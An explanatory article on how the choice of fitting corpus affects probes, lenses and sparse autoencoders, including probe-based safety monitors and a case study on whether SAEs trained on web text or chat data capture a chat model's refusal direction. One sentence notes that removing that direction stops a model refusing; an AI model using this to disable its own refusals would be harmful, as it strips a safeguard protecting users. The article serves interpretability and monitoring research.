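# How the choice of fitting data shapes probes, lenses and sparse dictionaries

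## What is fitted to data, and how the data enters

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Between input and output, it computes long lists of numbers that nobody can interpret by eye. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, have built small tools for reading these numbers. A probe is a classifier that scores one chosen property, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. A lens turns the numbers partway through the model into a ranking of words. A sparse dictionary splits them into many components, in the hope that each stands for one recognisable concept.

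Probes, lenses and sparse dictionaries are all fitted in much the same way. Someone runs a collection of texts, called the fitting corpus or calibration corpus, through the model, records the model's internal numbers, and computes the tool from an average over them. Text that makes up most of the corpus also makes up most of the average, and researchers have shown for all three tools that a different corpus can produce a noticeably different tool. This is a practical concern for monitoring. Google already runs probes on requests to its Gemini models, and live requests may not resemble the texts that engineers had when they built the probe.

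### Activations and the residual stream

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe what a layer does: it adds two terms to each token's vector. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms what is already at that position. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector after layer k is

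hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + attention output + MLP output

so at any depth it equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This running total is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by a fixed unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The results are scores, and a standard formula (the softmax) converts them into probabilities for the next token.

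The tools mostly assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so projecting an activation onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat the assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. They also describe a second hypothesis, superposition, under which a model represents far more concepts than an activation vector has coordinates. If that is right, a single coordinate (a "neuron") will usually mix several concepts, and anyone interpreting the model has to find the directions some other way.

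Early work on reading individual neurons showed that what a neuron appears to represent can depend on the corpus. The method involves no fitting. Researchers run a corpus through the model and look at the sentences that give a chosen neuron its highest values. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to BERT, an older language model from Google, using 624,712 sentences from four datasets. On questions from Quora, neuron 221 of the final layer looked like a detector for questions about song titles. On Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. On sentences from online novels, its top results included one character taking a walkie-talkie out of a coat and another pulling a document from a briefcase.

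Each reading looked sound on its own, as annotators found a shared pattern in 80% of the lists of a neuron's top ten sentences, compared with 14% of random lists. But across the four datasets, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed much of this to the datasets occupying separate regions of BERT's activation space, so that the sentences farthest along a given direction differ between datasets. They also tested whether directions kept their meaning across datasets by checking whether a given word grows steadily more or less common as a neuron's value rises. This held for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within any one dataset and for 1.9% in all four. That share is small but far above chance, so some directions seem to mean the same thing in all four datasets.

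Fitting gives the corpus a second way in. Write h for an activation and D for the fitting corpus. Most of the tools have a set of adjustable numbers and a loss, a measure of how badly the tool does on one activation, and fitting chooses the numbers that minimise

mean over D of [ loss on h ]

Suppose D is nine parts web text to one part dialogue. The mean is then 0.9 times the average loss on web text plus 0.1 times the average loss on dialogue. A change that slightly lowers the average loss on web text will lower the mean even if it raises the average loss on dialogue by several times as much.

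### Probes: class means and covariances

A probe needs labelled examples. Let y be +1 for an activation from a harmful text and −1 for one from a harmless text. A linear probe computes the score w·h + b, where w is a direction and b a constant, and logistic regression chooses them to minimise

mean over D of [ log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b))) ]

The loss is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign, and it grows steadily as the score moves further in the wrong direction. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses the same loss under the name binary cross-entropy. A request contains many tokens but needs a single score, so the simplest probe in the paper averages all the token scores.

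A method that needs less compute skips the minimisation and sets w to the average activation of the harmful examples minus the average activation of the harmless ones. With equal numbers in the two classes, this difference of means is twice the mean of y·h over D. The corpus affects w only through the two class averages, so anything that differs on average between the classes enters the direction, whether or not it relates to harm.

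An invented example shows how a difference-of-means probe can go wrong. Suppose activations have only two features. A harm feature always equals the label, which is +1 for harmful inputs and −1 for harmless ones. A formatting feature is +1 for a certain layout and −1 otherwise, and it matches the label in 95% of training cases, perhaps because the harmful examples all came from one source. The harmful class then has mean (1, 0.9), since 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the harmless class has mean (−1, −0.9). The difference is (2, 1.8), so the probe points along (1, 0.9). A harmful input with the formatting scores 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 in that direction, but the same content without the formatting scores only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. A harmless input with the formatting scores −0.1, so the probe barely separates these last two.

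Logistic regression does better here because it also responds to how the features vary within each class. In the simple case where both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, the best direction is the difference of means multiplied by the inverse of that matrix, which shifts weight away from features that vary a lot within a class. In the example, the harm feature never varies within a class, while the formatting feature does in 5% of cases. As training continues, the weight on harm grows without limit and the weight on formatting levels off at about 1.5.

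Logistic regression can separate harm from formatting here only because formatting and the label disagree in 5% of cases. If they had always matched, the two features would be identical throughout D, and nothing in the corpus would distinguish them. Logistic regression started from zero would then weight them equally, and a harmful input without the formatting would score 0. Noise also weakens the correction. If the harm feature varies randomly as much as the formatting feature does (a variance of 0.19 within each class), the covariance formula returns (1, 0.9), the same as the difference of means. Features in real activations are noisy, so a probe builder can't count on logistic regression to remove a coincidence in the data.

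Barez and colleagues give a real example of such a coincidence. A probe for parts of speech can succeed by tracking word frequency, because the two correlate. They add that even an accurate probe doesn't establish that the model uses the property. For a monitor, this second point may matter less than the first, since a monitor only has to stay accurate.

### Sparse autoencoders: how often a concept occurs

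The usual sparse dictionary is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It has two parts. An encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list z of non-negative numbers, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each entry of z. An entry together with its direction is a latent. Training minimises

mean over D of [ ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ]

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the entries of z, and λ sets how heavily it counts. One would rather penalise the number of non-zero entries directly, but as Barez and colleagues explain, that count has a derivative of zero almost everywhere and so gives gradient descent nothing to work with. The substitute has a side effect: it also pushes down the values of latents that ought to be active. A common variant,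 the top-k SAE, avoids this by keeping the k largest entries and setting the rest to zero.

The objective contains no labels marking deception or refusal as more important than the names of French towns, and a concept gets a latent only if the latent lowers the average error. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analyse an idealised model in which an activation is a sum of concepts lying in perpendicular directions, concept i is present on a fraction pᵢ of tokens, and each latent serves one concept. The total loss is then a sum of one term per concept, each weighted by pᵢ. In the simplest version, a concept is either absent or present at full strength. When present, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent and λ if it has one, so a latent for concept i lowers the average loss per token by pᵢ(1 − λ). With N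 latents, the loss is therefore lowest when they go to the N most frequent concepts.

As a second invented example, suppose concept A occurs once per million tokens in one corpus and once per thousand in another. Each corpus has 400 million tokens, so A occurs 400 times in the first and 400,000 times in the second. We train a dictionary of the same width on each, and in both corpora the rarest concept to get a latent, B, occurs once per 100,000 tokens, or 4,000 times. With λ = 0.1, a latent for B reduces the loss by 0.000009 per token. In the first corpus, a latent for A would reduce it by only 0.0000009, a tenth as much, so reassigning B's latent to A would raise the total loss. In the second corpus, a latent for A reduces the loss by 0.0009, a hundred times as much as one for B, so the dictionary gives A a latent.

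Four hundred examples might well be enough to locate the direction, but the dictionary's width is fixed and more common concepts fill it. Ten times as much text of the same kind wouldn't help, because it would bring 4,000 examples of the concept and 40,000 of the one just above the cut-off. A wider dictionary would help, and so would a corpus with a larger share of the concept.

The idealised model leaves a good deal out. Real concepts are not perpendicular, and because the error is squared, a concept that moves the activation a long way counts for more than its frequency suggests. Michaud and colleagues focus mainly on another complication, which is that some concepts vary continuously, like positions around a circle. An SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering such a concept with more and more latents. In one of their simulations, a single common continuous concept used so many latents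 that a dictionary with 100 million of them found only 3 million concepts. They leave open whether real dictionaries behave this way, but if they do, rare concepts are even less likely to get latents than the example suggests. The simple version of their model agrees with an earlier result from Anthropic, where SAEs picked up concepts roughly in order of frequency.

### Lenses: the contexts averaged over

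The oldest lens involves no fitting at all. The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer, applies the model's final normalisation, and multiplies by the unembedding matrix W:

scores = W · norm(h)

Applying the unembedding matrix directly to a middle-layer activation treats the remaining layers as if they added nothing. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found this method unreliable. On two of the models they tested, its top word was often the input token in more than half the layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, its output was also biased towards some words, by around 4 to 5 bits at most layers on their measure. For comparison, the final outputs of two language models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by 0.0068 bits. The likely reason is that a model represents the same information differently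 at different depths, so a middle-layer activation needs a translation learned from data before the unembedding matrix is applied.

Their tuned lens learns one for each layer, a matrix A and an offset b, and reads off W · norm(Ah + b). Fitting minimises

mean over D of [ KL(p ‖ q) ]

where p is the model's own final distribution over next tokens and q is the lens's distribution. KL divergence measures how far q is from p: for each token, multiply its probability under p by the logarithm of the ratio of p to q, and add up the results. It is zero only when the two agree. Belrose and colleagues fitted most of their lenses on held-out text of the kind the model had trained on, using 2¹⁸ tokens at each of 250 steps, or about 65 million tokens. They also moved a lens from the base model LLaMA to Vicuna, a chat model derived from it, and lost little accuracy. That comparison changed the model and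 kept the fitting corpus the same, so it doesn't bear on what a new corpus would do.

A simpler translation drops the probabilities and matches vectors. Let g be the activation that the model reaches at its last layer when it has h at the middle layer. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023) fits a matrix A by least squares, taking one random position from each text in a set. The ridge map adds a penalty on large entries and minimises

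mean over D of [ ‖Ah − g‖² ] + α‖A‖²

This problem has an exact solution, A = M(C + αI)⁻¹, where M is the mean over D of the products ghᵀ, C is the mean of the products hhᵀ, and I is the identity matrix. The corpus affects the solution only through M and C. If activations in D rarely have much of a component along some direction, C is close to zero in that direction, the penalty dominates, and the map shrinks that component towards zero. A concept missing from the fitting text may therefore also be missing from the readout.

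The Jacobian lens works differently, since it has no target to match. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a small disturbance. Nudge the activation h at position t, and the last-layer activations g shift at position t and at every later position t′. The table of rates at which each coordinate of g responds to each coordinate of h is a Jacobian matrix. The lens averages these matrices:

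J = mean over D of [ ∂g(t′) / ∂h(t) ], for all t′ ≥ t

and then reads an activation as W · norm(Jh). Their D was a set of one thousand prompts resembling pretraining text, the general text from which a model first learns. They average for a reason. The Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with whatever use that one prompt makes of the concept, and averaging over many contexts is meant to leave only the general part. What counts as general then depends on which contexts are in the average.

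Because J is a plain average, a Jacobian lens from a corpus that is half English and half Chinese is, before normalisation, the midpoint of the English lens and the Chinese one. The choice of corpus matters because the model's later layers are nonlinear. If they were linear, every context would give the same Jacobian. The corpus matters for the tuned lens and the ridge map for the same reason, since they also approximate a nonlinear function with a linear one. For example, the best straight-line fit to y = x² has slope 1 when the data is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and slope 3 when it is spread evenly between 1 and 2. Averaging the curve's derivative over each range gives the same slopes. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, call the corresponding effect in lenses corpus conditionality, meaning that the same activation gets a different top token when only the fitting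 corpus changes.

### Thresholds and measures

A monitor needs a threshold to turn a score into a decision. The texts used to choose it form the threshold set, which is separate from the fitting corpus and can have its own flaws. Kramár and colleagues, for example, fit a probe on training data, then pick the threshold that minimises a weighted mix of errors on validation data that shares no prompts with the training data.

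On a mix of harmless and harmful inputs, a monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. Even a small false positive rate matters because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. At a rate of 1%, a million harmless requests produce 10,000 false alarms. The most likely source of these alarms is hard negatives, which are harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a developer's request to check code for security holes.

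AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes but can also make them look better than they are. With the invented probe with direction (1, 0.9), nearly every harmful example in training scored 1.9 and nearly every harmless one −1.9, so a threshold of 1 would have looked safe. If no harmful request has the formatting when the probe is in use, they all score 0.1, while harmless requests score −0.1 or −1.9. The ranking is still perfect and AUROC is 1, but the false negative rate at the chosen threshold is 100%. Choosing the threshold on data that included harmful requests without the formatting would have exposed the problem, and a threshold of 0 would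 have fixed it without changing the probe.

For sparse dictionaries, L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower value means a sparser description. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the dictionary reproduces. It equals one minus the ratio of the mean squared reconstruction error to the mean squared distance of activations from their average. It is 1 if the dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly and 0 if it always returns the average.

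Explained variance is an average over a body of text, so it gives rare concepts little weight, just as the dictionary's training did. If a typical token has 50 active concepts of equal size, leaving out the concept from the second invented example, which occurs once per million tokens, lowers explained variance by about two parts in a hundred million. A dictionary can therefore score very well on its own corpus and still have no latent for the one concept that a safety team wants to watch.

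## Refusal in dictionaries trained on web text and on chat

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so a dictionary meant for safety work ought to have latents for refusal. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, November 2024) tests this with two dictionaries for the same small chat model, one trained on web text and one on conversations. In the preliminary results, the web-text dictionary did respectably on the usual measures but represented refusal poorly. The team had hoped that people could train a dictionary once and reuse it for any question about the model, but after these results they considered that much less likely.

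### The refusal direction as a target

Researchers rarely know in advance which latents a dictionary should contain, so they usually judge it by explained variance or by whether its latents look meaningful. Refusal is unusual because they can check the dictionary against a known result. Andy Arditi and colleagues had already shown that one direction in a chat model's activations largely controls refusal. Removing that direction from the activations makes the model stop refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests.

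To find the direction in their own model, Kissane and colleagues took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They recorded the activation at the last token before the model's reply and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean of h over harmful instructions − mean of h over harmless instructions

The formula for r is the same as for the difference-of-means probe and has the same weakness. But computing r doesn't involve a dictionary, so r is an independent target for both dictionaries.

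The next step is to see how much of r survives a dictionary. Replace every activation h with the dictionary's reconstruction ĥ and take the same difference. The decoder also adds a constant, which cancels in the subtraction. Writing dᵢ for the direction of latent i and zᵢ for its value, the result is

r̂ = sum over i of [ (mean zᵢ on harmful − mean zᵢ on harmless) · dᵢ ]

so each latent's coefficient is the difference between its average values on the two sets. If the dictionary has a latent for refusal, r̂ should be close to r and a few coefficients should account for most of it. If refusal has no latent of its own, r̂ will miss much of r, or many loosely related latents will each supply a small part.

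### Web text against conversations

The model was Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, which is tiny by current standards at half a billion parameters. Both dictionaries had 32,768 latents and were trained with identical settings on residual stream activations from a middle layer, using 400 million tokens. One was trained on the Pile, a large public collection of mostly web text, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of one million real conversations between people and various language models.

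Chat models take input in a template, in which special tokens mark where each speaker's turn starts and ends. Kissane and colleagues put both corpora into Qwen's template. They inserted each Pile passage as the user's message and followed it with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, but no reply. The web-text dictionary's training data therefore included the template's markers, but the text they surrounded was seldom a request.

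They then tested each dictionary on both corpora. The last column below shows how much worse the model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

| Fitting corpus | Test text | Explained variance | Active latents per token (L0) | Rise in next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | LMSYS | 81.2% | 57 | 0.390 |
| Pile | LMSYS | 75.4% | 75 | 0.502 |
| LMSYS | Pile | 74.2% | 71 | 0.616 |
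| Pile | Pile | 80.8% | 63 | 0.280 |

Each dictionary did better on its own kind of text, by about six points of explained variance, and needed fewer latents there. Each test used only 20 passages of 2,048 tokens. From these figures alone, one might reasonably conclude that the Pile dictionary was slightly worse for chat but still good enough to use.

The refusal tests showed a larger gap. Kissane and colleagues compared r̂ with r by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, and by squared error relative to the length of r. The chat dictionary was clearly closer on both measures. To see how many latents each dictionary needed, they ranked the latents by the size of their coefficients, kept the top k, and refitted the coefficients to r by linear regression. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to match r better than a single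 latent from the chat dictionary.

The top three latents in each dictionary help explain the difference. In the chat dictionary, the latent with the largest coefficient responds to the template markers at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal. The second responds to the same markers, often when the request involves sexual content. The third has a negative coefficient and responds to the markers at the end of harmless instructions. The Pile dictionary also has a latent for the end of harmless instructions, but its two largest coefficients belong to less relevant latents. One responds to template markers, often at the end of an assistant's reply, and the other responds mostly to line breaks in chemistry-related text.

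Kissane and colleagues also looked for the Pile dictionary's latent closest in direction to r. It responds to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" anywhere in a message. They interpreted it as a latent for mentions of harm in general, a broader concept than requests the model is about to refuse. The chat dictionary's closest latent was much better aligned with r and worked better for changing whether the model refused.

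These readings deserve some caution because the team called their inspection shallow and drew the example texts for both dictionaries from LMSYS. As with the BERT neurons, the choice of text matters, and the Pile latents might make more sense on Pile text. Even then, they wouldn't be a good description of refusal, and the regression test doesn't depend on anyone's reading of examples.

Kissane and colleagues attribute the gap to frequency. Text about harm is fairly common on the web, but instructions asking a model for help with something harmful are rare, so, like concept A in the invented example, they don't get a latent. This is plausible, but Kissane and colleagues didn't count how often such requests occur in either corpus. They also didn't train a wider Pile dictionary, which should recover refusal if the explanation is right. They suggested trying this on Google's dictionaries for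 Gemma 2 9B, which have up to a million latents.

A dictionary trained only on the users' instructions from LMSYS also beat the Pile dictionary on cosine similarity to r and on many of the other tests. It was trained on just 100 million tokens, a quarter as many as the Pile dictionary, which counts against the simpler explanation that the chat dictionary just had more useful text to learn from. Since r comes from the end of the instruction, before any reply, it makes sense that instructions alone would be enough.

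### Changing the model and changing the text

A base model has learned only to continue text, and developers make a chat model by training it further, or fine-tuning it, on dialogue. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, published earlier in 2024 by the same team (Kissane, Krzyzanowski, Conmy and Nanda), reported that a dictionary trained on the base model usually works on the chat model too. This suggests that fine-tuning changes little, which seems to conflict with the finding that refusal, which the base model was never trained to do, depends so much on the dictionary.

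The transfer study trained every dictionary on the Pile and varied the model, while the refusal study kept the model and varied the text. To compare the two influences, Kissane and colleagues extended the refusal study with two more dictionaries, trained on the base version of Qwen1.5 0.5B with the same two corpora, settings and chat template. The target r always came from the chat model. For refusal in this model, the dictionary's training text mattered more than whether it was trained on the base or chat model. The dictionary trained on the base model with LMSYS reconstructed r better than the one trained on the chat model with the Pile, and it also had a latent more closely aligned with r.

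The transfer study's own measurements show why average scores are not enough to judge a dictionary. When Mistral-7B-Instruct read Pile text, the chat model's own dictionary raised next-token loss by 0.08 and the base model's raised it by 0.10. The difference in explained variance was larger, with 69.2% for the chat model's dictionary and 60.9% for the base model's. On replies the researchers generated to about 50 instructions, those figures fell to 54.4% and 49.7%. Moving from web text to replies therefore lowered explained variance by about 15 points for the chat model's dictionary, while switching to the base model's dictionary lowered it by 8 points on web text and 5 on replies.

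On Qwen1.5 0.5B the order was reversed. Applying the base model's dictionary to the chat model on web text lowered explained variance by 17 points, while moving the chat model's own dictionary from web text to replies lowered it by fewer than 10. The refusal study used the same model, and there a base-model dictionary did better once it had been trained on conversations. The dictionaries in that study were trained with the chat template and these were not, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a dictionary can lose a lot of average accuracy when the model changes and remain the better one for a particular concept.

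Transfer does not always work. On the first version of Gemma 2B, inserting the base model's dictionary into the chat model raised the loss from 3.13 to 10.12, while the chat model's own dictionary raised it only to 3.19. Fine-tuning had changed that model's weights by an unusually large amount. In all three model families, dictionaries also failed on a few extremely large activations, mostly at the token that marks the start of a text. The researchers left these activations, less than 1% of the total, out of most of their tests. For Mistral, they fixed the problem by continuing to train the base dictionary on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, far fewer than the 800 million needed to train one from scratch.

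Later checks mostly agree with the earlier results. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that a dictionary for the base version of Gemma 2 2B added 0.863 to the loss in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model. Both tests used web text, so this is again evidence about the effect of changing the model rather than the text. An independent test, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, found that whether dictionaries transfer depends on the model and the kind of fine-tuning.

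Transfer may be weakest in the last layers. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studies a language model that generates text by filling in masked words, and finds that dictionaries trained on the base version transferred to the instruction-tuned version except at the deepest layer tested. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a base-model dictionary explained only 0.50 of the variance at the final block of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B. The kind of text also differed from the dictionary's training data, so the low figure can't be attributed to the change of model alone. Interventions based on the dictionary's latents still had the intended effect in all 30 cases tested, which is further evidence that average reconstruction only loosely predicts whether particular latents work.

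### Feature drift

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning keeps most of a model's existing concepts and changes when they become active. On this account, a dictionary from the base model still has the right directions for the fine-tuned model, even where the two models' activations differ. The usual explanation for transfer was that fine-tuning barely changes the activations, which the paper argues is incomplete.

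Galichin and colleagues trained top-k dictionaries with 65,536 latents on base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using 2 billion tokens of web text for each. Running the base models on LMSYS conversations instead of web text raised the unexplained share of variance by about 5%, and then switching to the chat models added another 2–3%. The change of text again had a larger effect than the change of model, this time with larger models and a different type of dictionary. Qwen2.5 was an exception, since neither change raised its unexplained variance much. Galichin and colleagues think this is because its base models had already been trained on a lot of conversation.

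To test the drift idea, they ran identical text through the base and chat versions of each model and kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of tokens depending on the layer. They divided the dictionary's squared error on the chat activation by the squared distance between the chat and base activations. The ratio fell between 0.3 and 0.7, so the dictionary's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The dictionary therefore captured at least some of what fine-tuning had changed.

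The active latents were often different. Of all the latents active in either version, between 10% and 50% were active in both, which is roughly 18 to 67 of each version's 100 active latents per token. Some turnover is unsurprising because the researchers had picked tokens whose activations had moved. It is more informative that the old dictionary still reconstructed those activations fairly well using a different selection of latents.

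Their case study is again on refusal, in Gemma 2 2B. They computed the refusal direction in the chat model and looked for latents in the web-text dictionary that were more active on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. The best combination of 64 such latents had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction. For a best fit, the square of the cosine is the share of the direction's squared length that the latents account for, which here is about 26%. When they chose latents by their activity in the base model instead, the cosine was 0.34, and only 5 of the 64 latents were the same. Interventions with the latents chosen in the chat model also changed how often it refused, so those latents seem to play a part in refusal.

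Galichin and colleagues treat this as evidence that fine-tuning puts old concepts to new use. It also fits the 2024 finding about data. Their dictionary had twice as many latents as the Pile dictionary and was trained on five times as many tokens, yet 64 of its latents still left about three quarters of the refusal direction unexplained. Krzyzanowski had already noticed that refusal was spread over many latents in another web-text dictionary for the same model, which led to the 2024 study. But Galichin and colleagues didn't repeat the refusal test with a dictionary trained on conversations, so their figures don't show how much better one would have done.

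If the drift account is right, it helps explain why a dictionary trained on the base model with chat data did so well in 2024. The directions that the chat model uses for refusal would already exist in the base model, and a dictionary could find them if its training text activated them often enough, which web text would seldom do. A base-model dictionary would still miss any concept that appears only through fine-tuning. The drift results don't rule out such concepts, because they come mainly from averages and from one behaviour. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studies a method of looking for them by training one shared dictionary on both versions of a model, so that researchers can track which concepts shift and which emerge.

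### Larger models and newer training recipes

Kissane and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was narrow. They studied one small model and one type of dictionary, the original one with a sparsity penalty. They also trained only one dictionary for each combination of model and corpus, although random seeds alone can change which latents a dictionary learns. In Qwen, a single latent was enough to match the effect of the refusal direction, but this may not carry over to other models. Another group found that it took combinations of latents to match the effect in Phi-3 Mini.

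Some evidence from a larger model already supported this. According to Kissane and colleagues, the interpretability researcher Thomas McGrath had reported that, for Llama 3 8B Instruct, dictionaries trained on LMSYS gave the most effective latents for chat applications, and that switching to non-chat text or to the base model made the latents worse.

In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison since, training two types of dictionary on seven instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 41 million tokens each. One recipe used the Pile, and another used a mixture of chat datasets that included LMSYS. Both joined documents end to end and cut the result into blocks of 2,048 tokens, as is common. A conversation can therefore follow unrelated text in the same block, and the model's attention mixes some of that text into the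 conversation's activations. Their own recipe used the same chat data but ran each conversation through the model separately, in the chat template.

GPT-4o rated latents from the Llama 3.2 3B dictionaries using the five contexts where each latent was most active. The share with a clear pattern was 7.0% with the Pile, 10.2% with chat data in blocks, and 21.1% with chat data kept in whole conversations. On this measure, keeping conversations whole made more difference than switching from web text to chat. The activations used for fitting therefore depend on the template and the boundaries between texts, as well as on the documents.

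Reconstruction improved most on the template's special tokens. At one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, switching from the Pile to chat data in blocks reduced squared error by a factor of about 13 on those tokens, but only 1.4 on tokens overall. Keeping conversations whole reduced it further, by factors of 1.8 and 1.06 respectively. This matters for refusal because the refusal direction comes from the end of the template, where a dictionary can perform poorly with little effect on its average score. The Pile blocks here lacked the template that Kissane and colleagues had added to theirs, so the absence of special tokens from the training text probably accounts for part of the gap.

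The test conversations also came from the same collections as the chat training data, which favours the dictionaries trained on chat. Even so, at an early layer of Llama 3.2 3B, one Pile dictionary had the lowest overall error of the three. The work by Li and colleagues supports the general claim that chat data makes better dictionaries for chat models. It didn't include a refusal test, so it leaves open whether the large refusal gap in Qwen1.5 0.5B appears in bigger models.

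Google's *Gemma Scope* (2024) trained a few dictionaries on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, using ordinary pretraining documents wrapped in chat markers. Dictionaries trained on the base model were almost as good when both kinds were tested on 1,024 of the chat model's own replies. None of the dictionaries had been trained on real conversations, so the comparison didn't measure what that training would add.

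*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor to *Gemma Scope*, describes dictionaries for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For the instruction-tuned versions, the team took dictionaries already trained on pretraining text and continued training them on conversations. The user prompts come from LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant, another public chat dataset, and the Gemma model being studied writes the replies. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues had proposed adapting an existing dictionary instead of training a new one, and also replacing the LMSYS replies, which come from many different models, with replies from the model being studied.

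Other recent releases still use base models or web text. The dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) cover seven Qwen models, six of them base versions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents dictionaries for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, because these are closer to what people use, but trains them on FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus. In the 2024 comparison, dictionaries trained on a chat model with web text did worse on refusal than those trained on a base model with conversations. Much wider dictionaries may not have this problem. Anyone planning to study refusal with them can check by repeating the test with 64 pairs of instructions, which requires no new training.

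## Dictionaries trained for one domain

A general dictionary covers conversation poorly, and safety teams care about subjects that are even rarer on the web, such as biological weapons. A wide enough dictionary would probably cover these subjects too, but the width needed soon becomes impractical. Researchers have therefore tried changing the fitting corpus so that a dictionary of ordinary size covers one chosen domain.

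### How rare a concept a dictionary can hold

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic measured how a dictionary's coverage of concepts depends on the frequency of those concepts. They trained three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but in the largest dictionary the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them.

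They then took 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They counted how often each name occurs in text similar to the dictionaries' training data, and checked whether each dictionary had a latent for it. A concept had a 50% chance of having a latent if its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of latents that ever activate. In the largest dictionary N was about 12 million, so that frequency was slightly less than once per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once per billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion latents that activate.

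This agrees with the idealised model, in which latents go to the most frequent concepts, but the measurement has a confound. The dictionaries' training text closely resembled Sonnet's own, so a rare element might lack a latent either because it seldom appeared in the dictionary's training text or because Sonnet never represented it clearly. The reconstruction can also preserve information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

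### Four ways to adapt a dictionary

Let D now be a corpus from the domain of interest. The most direct method is to train a new, usually small dictionary on D alone. Fine-tuning instead continues training a general SAE on D, and every latent can change.

A residual SAE leaves the general one untouched. If ĥ is the general SAE's reconstruction, a second SAE learns to predict the error h − ĥ. Writing ê for its output and z for its latents, training minimises

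mean over D of [ ‖(h − ĥ) − ê‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ]

and the combined reconstruction is ĥ + ê.

Oversampling means adding extra domain text to a general corpus and training one dictionary on the mixture. In the earlier invented example, concept A occurred once per million tokens of web text, below the cut-off of once per 100,000. Suppose A occurs once per thousand tokens in D, and D makes up 2% of the mixture. A's overall frequency is then 0.98/1,000,000 + 0.02/1,000, or about once per 48,000 tokens, which is enough for a latent. But D also adds many other concepts, and the latents they take up are no longer available for rare concepts in other subjects.

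### A comparison on textbooks

In 2024, a researcher in MATS, a training programme in AI safety research, compared direct training, fine-tuning and residual training on Gemma 2B. All the dictionaries were trained on residual stream activations at layer 12. The general SAE had 16 latents for every coordinate of the activation, while the direct and residual SAEs had 2. Each domain corpus contained 1 million to 10 million tokens from textbooks on one subject, such as high-school biology or college mathematics. Textbooks were a convenient substitute for material on subjects like cybersecurity, where large collections are harder to find.

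Inserting the general SAE's reconstruction into the model raises its next-token loss on the textbooks. The researcher asked how much of that rise each method undid:

(loss with general SAE − loss with adapted SAE) / (loss with general SAE − normal loss)

With the same number of active latents per token, fine-tuning and direct training did slightly better than the residual SAE. Fine-tuning is probably the best choice for someone who cares only about recovering the model's performance on the domain.

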